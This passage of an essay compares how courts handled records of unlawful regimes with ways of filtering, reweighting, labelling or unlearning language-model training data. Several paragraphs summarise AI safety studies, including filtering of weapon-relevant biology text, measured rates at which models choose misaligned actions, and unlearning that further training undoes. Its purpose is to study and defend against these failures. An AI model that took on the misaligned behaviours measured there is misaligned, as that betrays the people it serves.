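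## How have courts treated the records of illegitimate regimes?

Judges have often had to decide how much authority to give the acts of a regime that had no right to rule, because such regimes still leave behind marriages, debts, land titles and convictions. Most courts have upheld some of these acts and rejected others, usually based on what each act did and whom it served. Upholding them all would reward the people who seized power, but rejecting them all may leave a widow unable to prove that she was married.

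### Birth certificates in Namibia

After the First World War, South Africa governed the former German colony of South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate that required it to promote the inhabitants' well-being. The United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed and applied apartheid there. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and asked the International Court of Justice how other states should respond.

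In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia, and by 11 to 4 that members of the United Nations had to treat South Africa's acts concerning Namibia as invalid. But the court made an exception for acts whose effects other states could ignore only "to the detriment of the inhabitants of the Territory", such as registering births, deaths and marriages.

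The test is who would suffer if a foreign state ignored the regime's act. If Dutch officials refused to accept a Namibian birth certificate, the child might lose a nationality or an inheritance, while the South African government would lose nothing. During the hearings, the American representative argued that a sale of goods should also stand, even though it was made under commercial law that South Africa applied. In a separate opinion, Judge de Castro would have upheld private rights, including land register entries and civil court judgments, but not acts concerning public property and concessions.

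South Africa offered to hold a plebiscite, supervised jointly with the court, on whether Namibians wanted South African rule. The judges refused because they had already found the mandate validly terminated and needed no further evidence. They therefore never measured descriptive legitimacy, the degree to which Namibians accepted that rule.

The judges used South Africa's own records as evidence of what its government had done, even if a decree was void as law. South Africa wanted to submit more facts to show that it applied apartheid in good faith. The judges answered that its published laws and decrees, together with documents it had filed in the case, were enough to prove a flagrant denial of human rights.

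### Courts in northern Cyprus

Unlike registering a birth, which records something that has happened anyway, a court judgment can change who owns a house. A central dispute in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, was whether the Namibia exception covers judgments. Turkey had invaded the north of Cyprus in 1974, after a coup whose leaders wanted union with Greece. Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus in 1983, and only Turkey recognises it.

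The same court had already decided a land case, *Loizidou v Turkey* (1996). Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, owned plots in the north that Turkish troops kept her from reaching. The northern constitution purported to transfer them to the new authorities without compensation. The judges refused to give that provision legal effect under the European Convention on Human Rights, so Loizidou was still the owner. They mentioned the Namibia exception but declined to give a general theory of which northern laws were valid.

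One question in the 2001 case was whether Greek Cypriots still living in the north had to try the northern courts before complaining to Strasbourg. Cyprus argued that nobody should have to use courts that an illegal occupation had created. The majority held that people might have to use them where they offered a real prospect of redress. The judges reasoned that daily life continues under an unlawful regime, and that Greek Cypriots would be worse off with no courts at all, even if they had reservations about these. They also saw a contradiction in holding Turkey responsible for wrongs in the north while denying it any chance to correct them in courts there. They added that using the courts for this limited purpose did not make the regime legitimate.

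Judge Marcus-Helmons, whom Cyprus had chosen for the case, thought the majority had stretched the Namibia opinion too far. He read the opinion's exception as covering declarations of birth, marriage and death, and as accompanied by the 1971 judges' warnings against drawing conclusions from South Africa's presence. Judge Elisabeth Palm, joined by him and four others, objected that the northern courts got their authority from the same constitution that the Strasbourg judges had declined to recognise in Loizidou's case.

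Judge Fuad, whom Turkey had chosen, dissented for the opposite reason. He thought an inquiry might well find that the administration Turkish Cypriots had been building since 1963 had all the attributes of a state. His objection shows that one community can accept a court that its neighbours regard as imposed.

Marcus-Helmons was probably closer to what the judges of 1971 had in mind, but the majority had the better practical argument, since a tenant facing an unlawful eviction needs a judge immediately. But a judgment usually helps one inhabitant and harms another. Judges can apply the test of "to the detriment of the inhabitants" to birth certificates because everyone has the same interest in them, but they can't use it to decide which side should win a land dispute.

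In *Demopoulos v Turkey* (2010), the Strasbourg court extended the exception further, from birth certificates to a commission that the northern authorities had set up to deal with land they had taken. The court held that Greek Cypriots who had lost property in the north must apply to this commission before bringing a case to Strasbourg. The commission could offer restitution, exchange or compensation. Owners could also choose not to apply and wait for a political settlement.

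### The Confederate states

The US Supreme Court developed a similar test a century before the Namibia opinion. Texas joined the Confederacy in 1861, and its wartime government traded the state's US bonds for supplies. After the war Texas sued to recover them. In *Texas v White* (1869), Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that secession had no legal effect, which made the wartime government unlawful. But it was the only government Texans had, so its acts were generally valid if they were necessary to peace and good order, such as laws on marriage, inheritance, property transfers and compensation for injuries. Acts that supported the rebellion or aimed to defeat citizens' just rights were generally void.

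The court held the bond sale invalid because its purpose was to support the war. On paper it looked like any other sale of securities, so sorting Texan documents by type would have wrongly grouped it with valid transactions.

Later that year the Supreme Court decided *Thorington v Smith*, about a promise to pay $10,000 for land in Alabama. The parties had meant Confederate dollars, which were worthless by the time of the case. The Court enforced the promise, but only for what the Confederate money had been worth in US dollars when the parties made the contract. This is close to discounting a record, since the promise kept some of its stated value and evidence from outside the document determined how much.

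Chase's category of ordinary acts has a serious weakness because it also protects injustices that were part of everyday life, such as the buying and selling of people in the South. In *Osborn v Nicholson* (1872), the Supreme Court enforced a promise made in 1861 to pay for an enslaved man, although the Thirteenth Amendment had since abolished slavery. Chase dissented.

### Rhodesia

The white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in November 1965. The British Parliament responded with an Act, and an order under it barred the Rhodesian legislature from making laws. A few days before the declaration, the government had detained Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, without trial under emergency powers. The rebel legislature renewed those powers when they ran out, and Madzimbamuto's wife, Stella, challenged his continued detention.

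In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council held that the renewed emergency measures had no legal effect. Lord Reid, writing for the majority, left open whether a country's need for order could ever justify judges in upholding a usurper's acts. Even if it could, he reasoned, judges could not uphold acts that Parliament had expressly prohibited, whatever good those acts might do.

Lord Pearce dissented and proposed a test much like Chase's. He would have upheld acts reasonably required for the ordinary running of the country, so long as they did not impair rights under the lawful constitution or directly help the usurpers. He thought Madzimbamuto's detention passed. It is hard to agree, because locking up the government's opponents without trial seems an obvious way to help it stay in power. Pearce's conclusion shows that judges who agree on a functional test can still disagree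 about what function an act serves.

The majority's test avoids that problem but can hurt people who had nothing to do with the rebellion. In 1970 an English judge refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the Rhodesian judge who granted it had taken office under the rebel constitution. Britain later changed its law to allow recognition of such divorces. The Rhodesian authorities ignored the Privy Council's ruling, so it did not free Madzimbamuto.

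### Nazi criminal judgments

In 1998 the German parliament annulled whole classes of Nazi judgments. The statute applies to criminal judgments after 30 January 1933 that violated elementary ideas of justice and served to enforce or preserve the Nazi regime on political, military, racial, religious or ideological grounds. Like Radbruch's formula, it depends on how grave the injustice was. But it also names the People's Court (which tried political offences), the summary courts-martial and dozens of Nazi laws, so that victims and their families do not have to argue every case individually. On request, a prosecutor certifies that a given judgment is annulled. Ordinary convictions, such as most for burglary, still stand.

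The original list was incomplete, so Parliament added convictions for desertion and for sex between men in 2002, and for treason in wartime in 2009. The Nazis had made the section of the criminal code on sex between men harsher in 1935, and West Germany kept their version until 1969. The 2002 amendment annulled the Nazi-era convictions under that section, but the later ones stood until another statute annulled them in 2017. A developer who discounted only German judgments dated 1933 to 1945 would therefore keep later judgments that applied the same Nazi wording.

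### American slave cases

The American courts that upheld slavery were lawful at the time, and many still exist. They were imposed on the people they treated as property, but no statute annulled their decisions wholesale when slavery ended. In *Citing Slavery* (2020), the legal historian Justin Simard showed that American judges still cite cases in which an enslaved person was a party or was the property at issue. They cite these cases on contracts, property, evidence and many other subjects. In about four-fifths of the modern citations he examined, judges did not mention slavery.

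Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, measured the influence of slave cases on later courts. He drew two random samples of 200 cases decided before 1866, one of slave cases and one of American cases in general, and traced later citations to them through a Harvard database of nearly seven million decisions. Courts had cited the slave cases 8.6 times on average and the general cases 14 times, but a few heavily cited cases raised the second average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median was 5 citations for the slave cases and 4.5 for the general cases. Roughly a fifth of the cases in each sample had never been cited.

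Southern cases are a better comparison because 191 of the 200 slave cases came from the South. The 94 Southern cases in the general sample had a mean of 6.8 citations and a median of 3. Judges have therefore cited slave cases about as often as other cases from the same courts, which suggests they have not been avoiding them.

Simard also found that about 18 per cent of reported American cases are slave cases, cite a slave case, or cite a case that cites one. For the sample of 200 slave cases, the last group contained 19,798 cases. Simard assumed there were about 11,000 slave cases in all, or 55 times the sample, which scales that group up to roughly 1.09 million of 6.69 million reported cases, or 16 per cent. Slave cases and the cases that cite them directly add about 1.6 per cent.

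The estimate is probably too high because simple multiplication counts some cases more than once. Within the sample, 2,345 further citations led to cases already counted, and overlaps would become more common with 55 times as many slave cases. However, there may be more than 11,000 slave cases, which would raise the estimate.

The 18 per cent figure also doesn't measure the share of American law that slavery shaped. The 200 general cases had 27,794 cases two citations away, more than the slave cases had, so any large group of old cases will be close to a great deal of later law. Simard also points out that the count treats a passing mention the same as a detailed analysis, and includes citations by courts that rejected the earlier case. A chain of citations can also change subject, if a judge cites a slave case on one point and a later judge cites that decision on another. A developer who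 removed everything within two citations of a slave case could lose nearly a fifth of American case law, much of it with no meaningful connection to slavery.

Finding real influence requires reading the cases. John Townshend of Maryland left a will that freed the people he had enslaved and gave them his property, because he believed God would otherwise punish him. His brother and nephew argued that this belief was a delusion. In 1848 Maryland's highest court reversed a ruling that had mostly favoured the will, becoming one of the first American courts to adopt the "insane delusion" rule. The rule lets judges set aside any part of a will that rests on a belief they consider deranged, and courts across the United States still apply it.

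Simard argues that the judges' fear of free Black people probably influenced the decision, although he admits he can't isolate that influence. An English court had used the rule in 1826, and courts in New York and Pennsylvania soon adopted it without citing Maryland, so American law might well have the rule today even if Townshend had never freed anyone. Still, if Simard is right about Maryland, a rule can reflect the purposes of a slave society without mentioning slavery, and a search for offensive language would miss it.

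Simard thinks a doctrine is easiest to reconsider when slavery clearly influenced the decision behind it, the decision changed the law in an important way, and the change has had bad effects. Where one of these is missing, judges have more reason to keep the rule. For example, if a slave case established a rule that courts now find reasonable, they may see no need to revisit it.

### A label for slave cases

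In 2021 the editors of the Bluebook, the citation guide that most American law journals follow, adopted a proposal by Simard on citing cases involving enslaved people. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons* (2021) describes this as a rare change between editions. Under Rule 10.7.1(d), authors add "(enslaved party)" after a case in which an enslaved person was a party, and "(enslaved person at issue)" if the dispute was about an enslaved person who was not a party. For other cases involving enslaved people, authors write a suitable description.

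Before the plan's release, the legal scholars William Baude and Stephen Sachs attacked it in *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy. They mainly object that the rule confuses legal authority with moral authority. Lawyers usually flag a case to show that it carries more or less weight than a reader would expect, but a slave case about appeals procedure may state the procedure correctly and still bind courts. They add that the rule would put the same label on *Dred Scott*, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens, and *Somerset v Stewart*, the English case in which an enslaved man won his freedom. Later cases that merely repeat what a slave case decided would get no label. Baude and Sachs would leave it to authors to mention slavery where it matters.

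Simard replies that lawyers have not earned this trust. Property casebooks of the 1920s and 1930s presented slave cases as ordinary illustrations of legal principles, without comment. Electronic searches now take lawyers straight to a useful sentence, so they don't need to read the facts.

*Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* (Ziff, 2023) describes a 2004 case in which North Carolina's highest court quoted an 1852 opinion on the importance of fair dealing "between man and man". The court replaced "man and man" with "[persons]" but did not mention that the property in dispute in 1852 was an enslaved woman. The edit made the sentence more inclusive and removed a clue to its age. Developers who tidy up old text before training a model could easily do the same.

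Ziff also describes a case in which a state made a legal mistake by ignoring the context of a precedent. In 1910 Colonel Charles Johnson lent documents to North Carolina's historical commission and kept the right to take them back. When his descendants asked for them about a century later, the state argued that the loan had ended at his death and that it now owned the documents. It relied almost entirely on *Largent v Berry*, an 1856 case about a loan. The state's court of appeals rejected the argument in 2012 because *Largent* concerned a parent's transfer of an enslaved person to a child, and special rules governed such transfers.

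Largent's history supports Simard's claim that slave cases can mislead modern lawyers about ordinary law. But the state's lawyers had clearly described the slavery context in their brief and still misapplied the case, so a label would have given them no new information. Knowing which rules applied only to enslaved people would have helped them more.

Ziff points out that this rule is in the part of the Bluebook for academics, not the part for practising lawyers. Courts that require lawyers to follow the Bluebook therefore don't automatically require the label, but Ziff thinks they should require it. The label would warn readers about a doubtful precedent and make writers check where it came from. Some writers might cite a different case to avoid the trouble, which Ziff would welcome.

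Baude and Sachs also predict that writers will stop tracing rules back beyond 1865, and they object because this hides a rule's past. Whether they are right depends on the newer case cited instead. If it gives its own reasons for the rule, the rule has gained independent support. If it only repeats the slave case, the writer still relies on that case but has dropped the label. Baude and Sachs have a strong point about legal authority, since the label can't show how much a case should count. But the label can still help readers find cases that need a closer look, provided that nobody treats it as settling how much those cases should count.

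### What a data curator could borrow

Someone choosing training data from the land court's archive could start by assessing its records separately, as most of these judges did. Under Chase's test, a sale of goats between two villagers would stand, but the grant of the pasture to the settler would probably fail as an attack on the villagers' just rights. Under the Namibia exception, a register of village births would remain valid.

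The land register is a harder case. De Castro would keep entries that record private rights but not concessions of public property, and the magistrate had in effect made the pasture public by finding that it had no owner. A curator who kept every register entry as routine paperwork would keep the settler's title too. As with the Texan bonds, the curator needs to know what the entry did as well as what kind of document it is.

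Curators could also ask who would be harmed if a record disappeared. Deleting the whole archive might destroy the only written evidence of which families lived in the district, and their descendants may need it for a land claim. No descendant would be worse off if a developer stopped using the eviction orders as examples of good judgment. The developer could keep the orders as evidence of what the court did, as the judges in the Namibia case did with South Africa's decrees.

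Some classes of records are so plainly bad that reviewing each record individually wastes time. The German approach is attractive for these, especially because parliament published its list. People whose convictions were missing from the list could see this and demand a change. If a company removed certain courts' records from its training data without disclosing it, nobody could object in this way.

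### Where the analogy fails

Judges decide whether a record should have legal effect, whereas a learner needs to know what the record is evidence of. If a clerk wrote the wrong ages on a marriage certificate, the couple who relied on it still deserve protection, but a learner can't use those ages to find out how old people were when they married.

The records that judges are most willing to uphold can be among the most misleading about what people valued. The South African appeal court's decision about the dead twin's cattle would easily pass Chase's test, because it settled an ordinary inheritance dispute between two brothers. Yet the judges rejected nearly all the evidence of local custom. Records of political trials are among the first that courts void, but they may preserve defendants' own explanations of what they were resisting. A curator who followed the courts in choosing which records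 to keep could admit many inherited errors and discard some of the evidence against them.

Judges in these cases could also rely on someone else's finding that the regime was unlawful. The United Nations had condemned the northern Cypriot republic and South Africa's presence in Namibia, and the British Parliament had outlawed Rhodesian legislation. Colonial courts, however, generally acted lawfully under the colonising state's own law, and the international law of the time mostly allowed colonies. A curator would probably find no such ruling on the land court, and would have to choose among conflicting theories of legitimacy.

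Finally, lawyers can weaken a precedent by no longer citing it. The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025), an Associated Press article, reports that Simard's team had identified more than 12,000 slavery rulings. In it, the historian Dylan Penningroth says that nobody needs to remove them from the books, because they lose their power once lawyers stop relying on them. That remedy doesn't work for a language model that has already learned from the land court's judgments, because they can affect its answer to the herder even if nobody has cited them for a century.

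## Can training data be filtered or reweighted to correct for its source?

A developer who thinks the land court's judgments are poor evidence of what the villagers valued can discount them, giving them less weight, or none, because of their source. The developer can remove the judgments before training, reduce their influence or label them during training, or try to make the model forget them afterwards.

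### 900 court records and 100 assembly records

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 records of disputes over grazing land. The land court produced 900 of them, and 810 of those (90 per cent) apply rule A, that common grazing creates no property. Village assemblies produced the other 100, and 20 of those apply rule A. A learner that counts every record equally finds 83 per cent support for the rule. If each court record instead has a weight of w, and each assembly record a weight of 1, then:

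share supporting rule A = (810w + 20) ÷ (900w + 100)

| Weight of a court record | Share supporting rule A | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 331 |
| 1/12 | 50% | 288 |
| 0 | 20% | 100 |

The effective sample is the number of equally weighted records that would give a similarly precise estimate. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a weight of 0.1, that is 190² ÷ 109, or about 331. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the 53 per cent figure by about five points either way.

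The choice of weight affects the result far more than chance does. Above 1/12, most of the weighted evidence supports rule A, and below 1/12, most of it opposes the rule. The 1,000 records don't show that the right weight is 0.1 rather than 0.05, so a developer who picks 0.1 because it is a round number is also choosing the result that favors rule A. The effective sample size is misleading too, because the formula assumes that the records err independently. If three magistrates under the same orders wrote all 900 judgments, those judgments contain much less information than 900 independent ones would.

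A single weight for the whole court also wastes evidence. At a weight of 0.1, the court's 90 rulings against rule A, its most informative, count as only nine records.

### Removing records before training

To remove records, a developer needs a way to find them among millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They first searched every document for terms on a list. They then used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to decide whether to remove each document that contained at least two of the terms. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, about 8 per cent of all pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

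The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. The models did poorly on questions about the removed topics but did as well on unrelated questions as a model trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. Although false, the magistrate's finding that the villagers had no idea of ownership is precise knowledge of this kind, so a filter could stop a model from repeating it. A tendency to trust registered titles over long use is more like a propensity. A model could learn it from thousands of ordinary texts about property, so filtering is less promising against it.

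Filtering can still somewhat change how a model tends to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a training corpus, about 9 per cent of the documents, and then asked models how an AI assistant would act in various situations. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31 per cent of the time. A third model was trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of its training data. It chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time. Combining filtering with the invented documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone. If the same holds for property norms, removing the land court's judgments would help less than adding good examples of how villagers settled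 disputes.

Developers can also filter the smaller datasets they use after pretraining, but the evidence that this works is weaker. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that removes examples likely to make a model misbehave. In one audit of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped. When a random half of the data was removed instead, the score rose by 0.21, so training on less data did not by itself limit the rise.

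### When bad data makes correction easier

Removing bad text can also make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. More 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. On one toxicity test, the model trained without 4chan text scored 41 out of 100, and the model trained with 10 per cent scored about 50.

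The researchers then tried to correct the models by steering, or finding the internal activity associated with toxicity and shifting it while the model writes. Weak steering reduced the clean model's toxicity score to 36 and that of the model that had seen 4chan to 16. The advantage was greatest when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the training data. Li and colleagues explain that exposure gives the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so developers can suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities. Two common fine-tuning methods also worked better on the exposed models, though the improvement was less than two points for one of them.

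Tice and colleagues found something similar when they trained one model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. The model behaved worse at first. After the same post-training as the others, it behaved better than the model that had never seen the extra documents. But they also found ways of adding bad examples that left a model worse even after post-training.

These results give some support to Caputo's suggestion that a model may need to know evil to identify good, but they may not extend to colonial judgments. Abuse on 4chan is easy to recognise, but an eviction order may be courteous, well reasoned and resemble a fair judgment in everything but its premise. To steer a model away from that premise, developers would need examples that isolate it, such as pairs of judgments that differ only in whether long use counts as evidence of ownership.

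### Giving records less weight during training

A developer who wants to keep a court's judgments in the training data but reduce their influence can give them less weight in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The developer needs to know each document's source, choose a weight for that source, and multiply the document's loss by that weight. Showing the model the judgments less often serves a similar purpose. In principle, the model then learns from the court in proportion to the court's weight.

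In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that reweighting training examples influenced deep networks early in training but mattered less and less as training continued, provided that the network could fit all its training data. A network with enough capacity can eventually fit both the heavily and the lightly weighted examples, so the weights no longer force a trade-off between them. Some standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its data restored part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to set them to produce the intended weighting. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of why the effect fades.

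These studies are about classifiers trained on the same examples many times. A large language model may be trained on most documents only once or a few times, so weights probably matter more for it. But old judgments often appear in several databases and collections, so a developer who gives one copy a weight of 0.1 may leave five others at full weight.

A model also does not necessarily learn in proportion to the weight. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that a model's learning of facts can jump when their share of the training mixture passes a threshold that depends on the model's size. Halving the court's share might therefore change almost nothing, or it might stop a small model from learning the rule while a larger one still learned it. The formula for the 1,000 records describes a simple count, so a developer would have to test what a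 trained model does at each weight.

Even if weighting works as intended, it reduces problems of content and error only to the extent that the assembly records are better than the court's. It also doesn't settle the question of authority, because giving a court's rule a tenth of the weight doesn't change whether the court had the right to impose it.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

One way to avoid choosing weights by hand is to trust sources that agree with each other. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed the standard method in 1979, to infer the truth about patients from several recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of the field. It needs several raters' answers to the same questions. As *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains, the method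 uses its current best guesses of the true answers to estimate how often each rater is wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. It ends with probable answers and a reliability estimate for each rater.

The Dawid–Skene method does well when most raters are reliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, with three of the twelve answering each question. A majority vote was right 81 per cent of the time, and Dawid–Skene was right 88 per cent of the time.

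*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumption that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. This assumption fails for the land court because magistrates who follow the same orders make the same errors. We can see the result by treating each of the 1,000 records as one answer to the question of whether the villagers accepted rule A, and estimating a single accuracy figure for each source.

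Most records favour rule A, so the procedure's initial estimate is that the villagers accepted it. Measured against that estimate, the court is right 90 per cent of the time and the assemblies 20 per cent. Because 20 per cent is worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, the method reverses the assemblies' answers. Their 80 records against rule A now count as evidence for it. The method therefore gives a probability close to 1 that the villagers accepted a rule their own assemblies usually rejected, and further rounds do not change this result.

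Starting the procedure from the opposite guess would have produced accuracy estimates of 80 per cent for the assemblies and 10 per cent for the court, with just as much certainty that the villagers rejected the rule. Both solutions fit the records equally well. The usual way to choose between them is to assume that most raters are better than chance, which here means assuming that the institution with the most clerks was telling the truth.

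Newer versions of the method partly address shared errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) mentions some that account for groups of similar raters or for correlated behaviour. Such a model might treat the 900 judgments as close to a single opinion. But there would still be two sources that disagree, and no way to determine from agreement which one is right.

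Evidence from outside the two sets of records could help the developer decide how much weight to give the court's records. If boundary stones and neighbours' accounts established the custom in thirty of the disputes, the developer could check how often the court got those thirty right and set the weight accordingly. The thirty might be unusual, since custom is easiest to establish where it was strongest, but the weight would at least depend on something other than the court's output. This leaves open who should judge the evidence and set the weight.

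### Correcting biased verdicts

The methods so far weight a record by its source. Label-bias correction also uses the verdict in the record and whom it affected. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a simple version, called reweighing, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). The weight for each combination of group and verdict is the number of cases expected if verdicts were unrelated to group, divided by the number that actually occurred.

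Suppose the land court heard 100 claims from settlers and upheld 60, and heard 100 from villagers and upheld 10. It upheld 35 per cent of all claims, so if the claimant's group had made no difference, 35 villagers would have won. Each villager's win therefore gets a weight of 35 ÷ 10, or 3.5, and each villager's loss a weight of 65 ÷ 90, or about 0.7. Settlers' wins get about 0.6 and their losses about 1.6. In the weighted data, both groups win 35 per cent of the time, and a developer can train any ordinary classifier on it. The rare rulings for villagers now count for more than the court's other rulings, which a single weight for the whole court could not achieve.

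Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, justify reweighting training examples to correct for biased labels. They assume that the true labels meet some standard of fairness, such as equal success rates, and that a biased labeller departs from the truth only as much as the bias requires. They prove that training on suitably weighted examples is then equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of cases. To find the weights, they train a classifier, measure how far it falls short of the standard, adjust the weights and train again.

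In one test, researchers took a standard set of handwritten digit images and changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on the corrupted labels was 88.2 per cent accurate on correctly labelled images. With the correction it reached 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent of a classifier trained on the true labels. But the correction used the true proportion of 2s, which the researchers supplied, and nobody can give a developer the equivalent figure for how many villagers should have won.

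*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that reweighting can recover the best possible classifier under one simple model of bias, in which some of a group's positive labels turn negative at random. The land court's errors were not random if it was most likely to reject villagers whose pasture a settler wanted.

Jiang and Nachum also assume that the labeller, though biased, "has the intention of being accurate". That may be true of a tired examiner, but not of a magistrate under orders to find land for settlers. Equal success rates are also a doubtful standard of fairness in the example. They make sense if the two groups' claims were equally good on average, but if most of the villagers had used the pasture for generations and most of the settlers had just arrived, a rate of 35 per cent for each is unfair to the villagers.

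The correction also depends on some villagers having won. If the court had rejected all 100 of their claims, there would be no wins to weight more heavily. If the court heard claims only from individuals, a model trained on the corrected data might award more private plots to villagers while still treating villages as unable to own land. Label-bias correction can therefore reduce one kind of inherited content, the unequal application of a rule, without changing the rule itself. It reduces inherited error only if the court was mostly trying to find the truth.

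### Labelling the source

A developer can instead keep the records at full weight and label each one with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the name of each document's website before its text for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. The last 10 per cent uses unlabelled text, because models trained only on labelled documents did worse when a prompt had no label. For the land court's records, the label might name the court, the year and the population it ruled.

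A source label makes it easier for a model to learn that the court and the assemblies had different rules, and to keep the magistrate's opinions separate from the villagers'. This could reduce inherited error without removing any data. Labeling is also the only one of these methods that helps with inherited lack of authority. It may help the model tell the herder whose rule it was, so that she can object to it, although it can't give the court's rule any authority.

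Labeling training data by source is less useful when prompts have no label, and most users don't supply one. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the kind of source. With short prompts, the models trained with labels did worse than those trained without them. The same problem could affect a herder who asks a one-line question about her family's claim.

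Labels might also teach a model which sources to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on text with random tags, some of which marked information that was useful for answering other questions in the training data. The models later learned more from new text that carried the useful tags. Labels could therefore lead a model to rely on the assemblies over the court, but only if the answers it trains on agree with the assemblies. If a developer took those answers from the present land registry, which copied its entries from the court, the model would learn to rely on the court.

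A stronger label, such as "this judgment was unjust, do not follow it", may not work better. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested similar warnings on computer code with security flaws. A small model produced flawed code 17 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 83 per cent after fine-tuning on flawed code without warnings, and 77 per cent after fine-tuning on flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model had learned to write the warning and then the flawed code. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant, although that doesn't prove that warnings have no effect, and larger models may do better.

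*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides similar evidence about facts. Researchers trained models on documents with disclaimers stating that the contents were false. When asked, the models easily recognised the disclaimers, but the training still changed what they believed. The disclaimers weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. In the example, the court's claim that a village had no idea of ownership is false but not absurd, so a disclaimer might do little to stop a model from absorbing it.

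Labels worked better in an experiment where the developer also used them in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that marks each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then asks the model to continue a non-toxic one. The model trained this way had a toxicity score of 19 on one test, compared with 41 for a model trained on clean text without labels, but on another test the scores were 30 and 31. A land office could ask its model to answer from the assemblies' records, but it would have to do so in every prompt.

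### Unlearning after training

If a model has already been trained on the court's records, its developer can try machine unlearning. The developer chooses a set of documents for the model to forget, and usually another set for it to retain, then adjusts the model until it does badly on the first set and still does well on the second.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the documents. Much of what researchers call unlearning only suppresses certain answers, and abilities derived from the documents can remain. For example, a model that refuses to quote the land ordinance might still reject every claim based on common use.

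The unlearning methods that need the least computation may be unable to meet the stricter goal. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that a method can't in general match retraining if it uses only the documents to be forgotten and no information about the order of the training data. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure, so at least one of them must end up different from the retrained model.

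Further training can also undo suppression quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus, trained models on the rest, and measured how much medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 150,000 after filtering followed by a standard unlearning method. When they instead pushed the model away from medical text at intervals throughout pretraining, it needed 2.09 million. That is about twenty times as many as after filtering alone, but still only 0.01 per cent of the tokens the model had seen in pretraining.

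Filtering looks much less effective here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, but the measures differ. Matching another model at predicting medical text is easier than answering specialised questions about weapons.

The main danger for the land office is that it might restore the court's rule itself, without any attacker, by fine-tuning the model on its current files, many of which apply the rule. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that tests on a model are not enough to show that information has gone from a whole system, which may include databases, stored memories and later updates. If the office made its model unlearn the judgments but left them in the database the model searches, it would get the same answers as before.

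### Reasoning that survives in later texts

Even after perfect unlearning, a model could know the court's rule from later texts. A filter that looks for the court's name or for documents from before independence would miss a modern textbook that says, without citing anything, that grazing rights in the district "have never amounted to property". Wider filters soon catch too much, since about 18 per cent of reported American cases are slave cases or are within two citations of one.

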